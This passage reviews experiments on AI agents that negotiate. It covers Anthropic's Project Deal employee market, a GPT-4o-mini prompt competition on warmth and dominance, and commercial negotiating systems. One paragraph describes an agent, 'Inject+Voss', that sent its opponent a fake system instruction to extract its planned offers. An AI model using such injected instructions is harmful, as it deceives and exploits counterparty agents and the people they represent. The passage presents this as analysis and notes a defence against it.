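This experiment used the same proposal messages throughout, so unlike most studies, it separates typed acceptance from the mechanisms that make agents honour it. Mediation also gave agents a vote on the rules, so the experiment does not completely isolate binding acceptance. The prompts told agents that they owed each other no loyalty, which may have made them more likely to cheat than an ordinary assistant would be.

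### Real goods without a preset protocol

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then traded in a Slack channel, and no human could intervene or approve a deal.

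The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

The agents negotiated in natural language, without a preset protocol, but the market had some rules. The software called on agents in random order, and each could then post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The two sides also wrote up each deal and confirmed it, which removes much of the doubt about whether a chat has ended in agreement. The random order probably made speed less useful than in Microsoft's market, since an agent had to wait for its turn however fast it could reply.

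In one of the published sales, the agents made alternating offers although no rule required it. The seller's agent suggested about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent replied with $65, and the buyer's agent agreed. A typed protocol would have changed little here, except that the buyer's agent would have had less room to follow its owner's request that it talk like a lonely cowboy.

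Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and items. Only one led to real exchanges, and the participants did not know which. In two copies, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. These are the estimated effects of having Opus instead of Haiku:

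| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling an item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying an item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. They come from comparing sales of the same item, because the raw averages exaggerate the gap. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so the two groups probably bought different things. Anthropic says even the adjusted estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

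Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also reports large differences in negotiating skill between models in simulated consumer markets. Anthropic's result shows that such differences can appear when agents negotiate over people's real belongings, although the Haiku deals were never carried out.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They gave their deals an average fairness rating of 4.06, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus, on a scale where 4 is fair and each end is unfair to one side. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. In a more direct comparison, 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results after seeing both. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's. With so few people, this is consistent with no preference or with a moderate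 one for Opus.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews accounted for nearly all of that gap.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A typed proposal would not have prevented this mistake.

The volunteers were Anthropic employees who received money to spend. Some asked their agents to be nice, and hardly anyone had a reason to cheat. Almost half said they would pay for such a service, but strangers trading for profit might judge it differently. The experiment had no comparison group of employees who traded for themselves, so it cannot show whether agents made more or better deals than their owners would have.

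The experiment also had no version with typed proposals. Its design would suit such a test well, because running parallel markets with the same people and items removes much of the noise. Two markets could use free conversation and two could require typed proposals, with the same model in all four.

### Warmth and dominance in open dialogue

Instructions made a clearer difference in a much larger competition. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited people from around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents used the small model GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came mainly from the prompts. In the final round, 197 agents met in every possible pairing, and each pair swapped roles and negotiated again. The preliminary and final rounds included 180,098 negotiations in total.

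The agents bargained in free dialogue over a rental contract, an employment contract, or the price of a table or chair, and could walk away at any time. On average, they reached a deal in 75% of negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over employment and 63% over the rental.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness about one's own interests). Warm agents reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall, but fewer per completed deal. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached.

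An agent can gain by conceding because it scores far fewer points when a negotiation fails than when it ends in a deal. In the employment negotiations, each side got 500 points without a deal and averaged 1,634 across all negotiations. Since 69% of negotiations ended in a deal, each deal was worth an average of about 2,140 points to each side. An agent that raised its deal rate to 79% could concede about 200 points per deal and still do as well as before.

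The researchers did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other ways, and the main analysis adjusted only for dominance. Warmth may also matter less in some negotiations. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

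MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt demanded ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", combined rapport with instructions to use what it learned to gain as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and gaining value.

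Two other successful agents exploited features of language models. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, limits and options before bargaining and hid this reasoning from the other side. A protocol with a separate private field would let every agent do the same. "Inject+Voss" sent its opponent a fake system instruction asking for a list of its planned offers, including its best and final one, and then used the answer against it. Restricting messages to numbers would have prevented this attack, but a typed protocol that also allows free text would not.

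GPT-4o-mini was already a small model during the February 2025 competition. In 2026, *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* reported negotiating agents that outperform trained Yale MBAs. Stronger agents might resist crude tricks such as the fake system instruction and respond differently to warmth.

### Negotiating agents in commercial use

Companies already use agents for similar work. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using a system from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not handle one by one. MIT Sloan names Maersk and Vodafone as other users of negotiating agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also lists procurement systems at Boeing and BP, as well as Accio, which Alibaba offers to buyers looking for suppliers. None of these accounts gives results for the deals.

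Two developers describe designs in which the language model does not set the terms alone. Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, written after the company took part in the competition, recommends letting a language model handle the wording while ordinary programs do the calculations and enforce limits. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods. This agent has much the same three parts as the one that haggled over Craigslist items.

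Pactum sells such systems, and FishBargain's developers said their project had just started. Both designs show what practitioners consider necessary, and they are consistent with the experiments in which models accepted losing deals or confused a unit price with a total. However, they are not evidence that such designs improve results in use.

Savings figures alone would not settle that. Walmart's agents handle small contracts that might otherwise not be negotiated at all, so it may be fair to compare their results with the old terms. For a large contract, the fair comparison would be with an experienced buyer. Suppliers who agree to bargain with an agent may also be more flexible than those who refuse, and an average over completed deals omits failed negotiations.

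A company could learn more by randomly assigning similar contracts to an agent that makes typed offers, an agent that negotiates in free text, or its usual process. It would have to count failed talks and later disputes as well as prices, because a supplier that accepts 3% less but delivers late may cost the company more than the discount saves.
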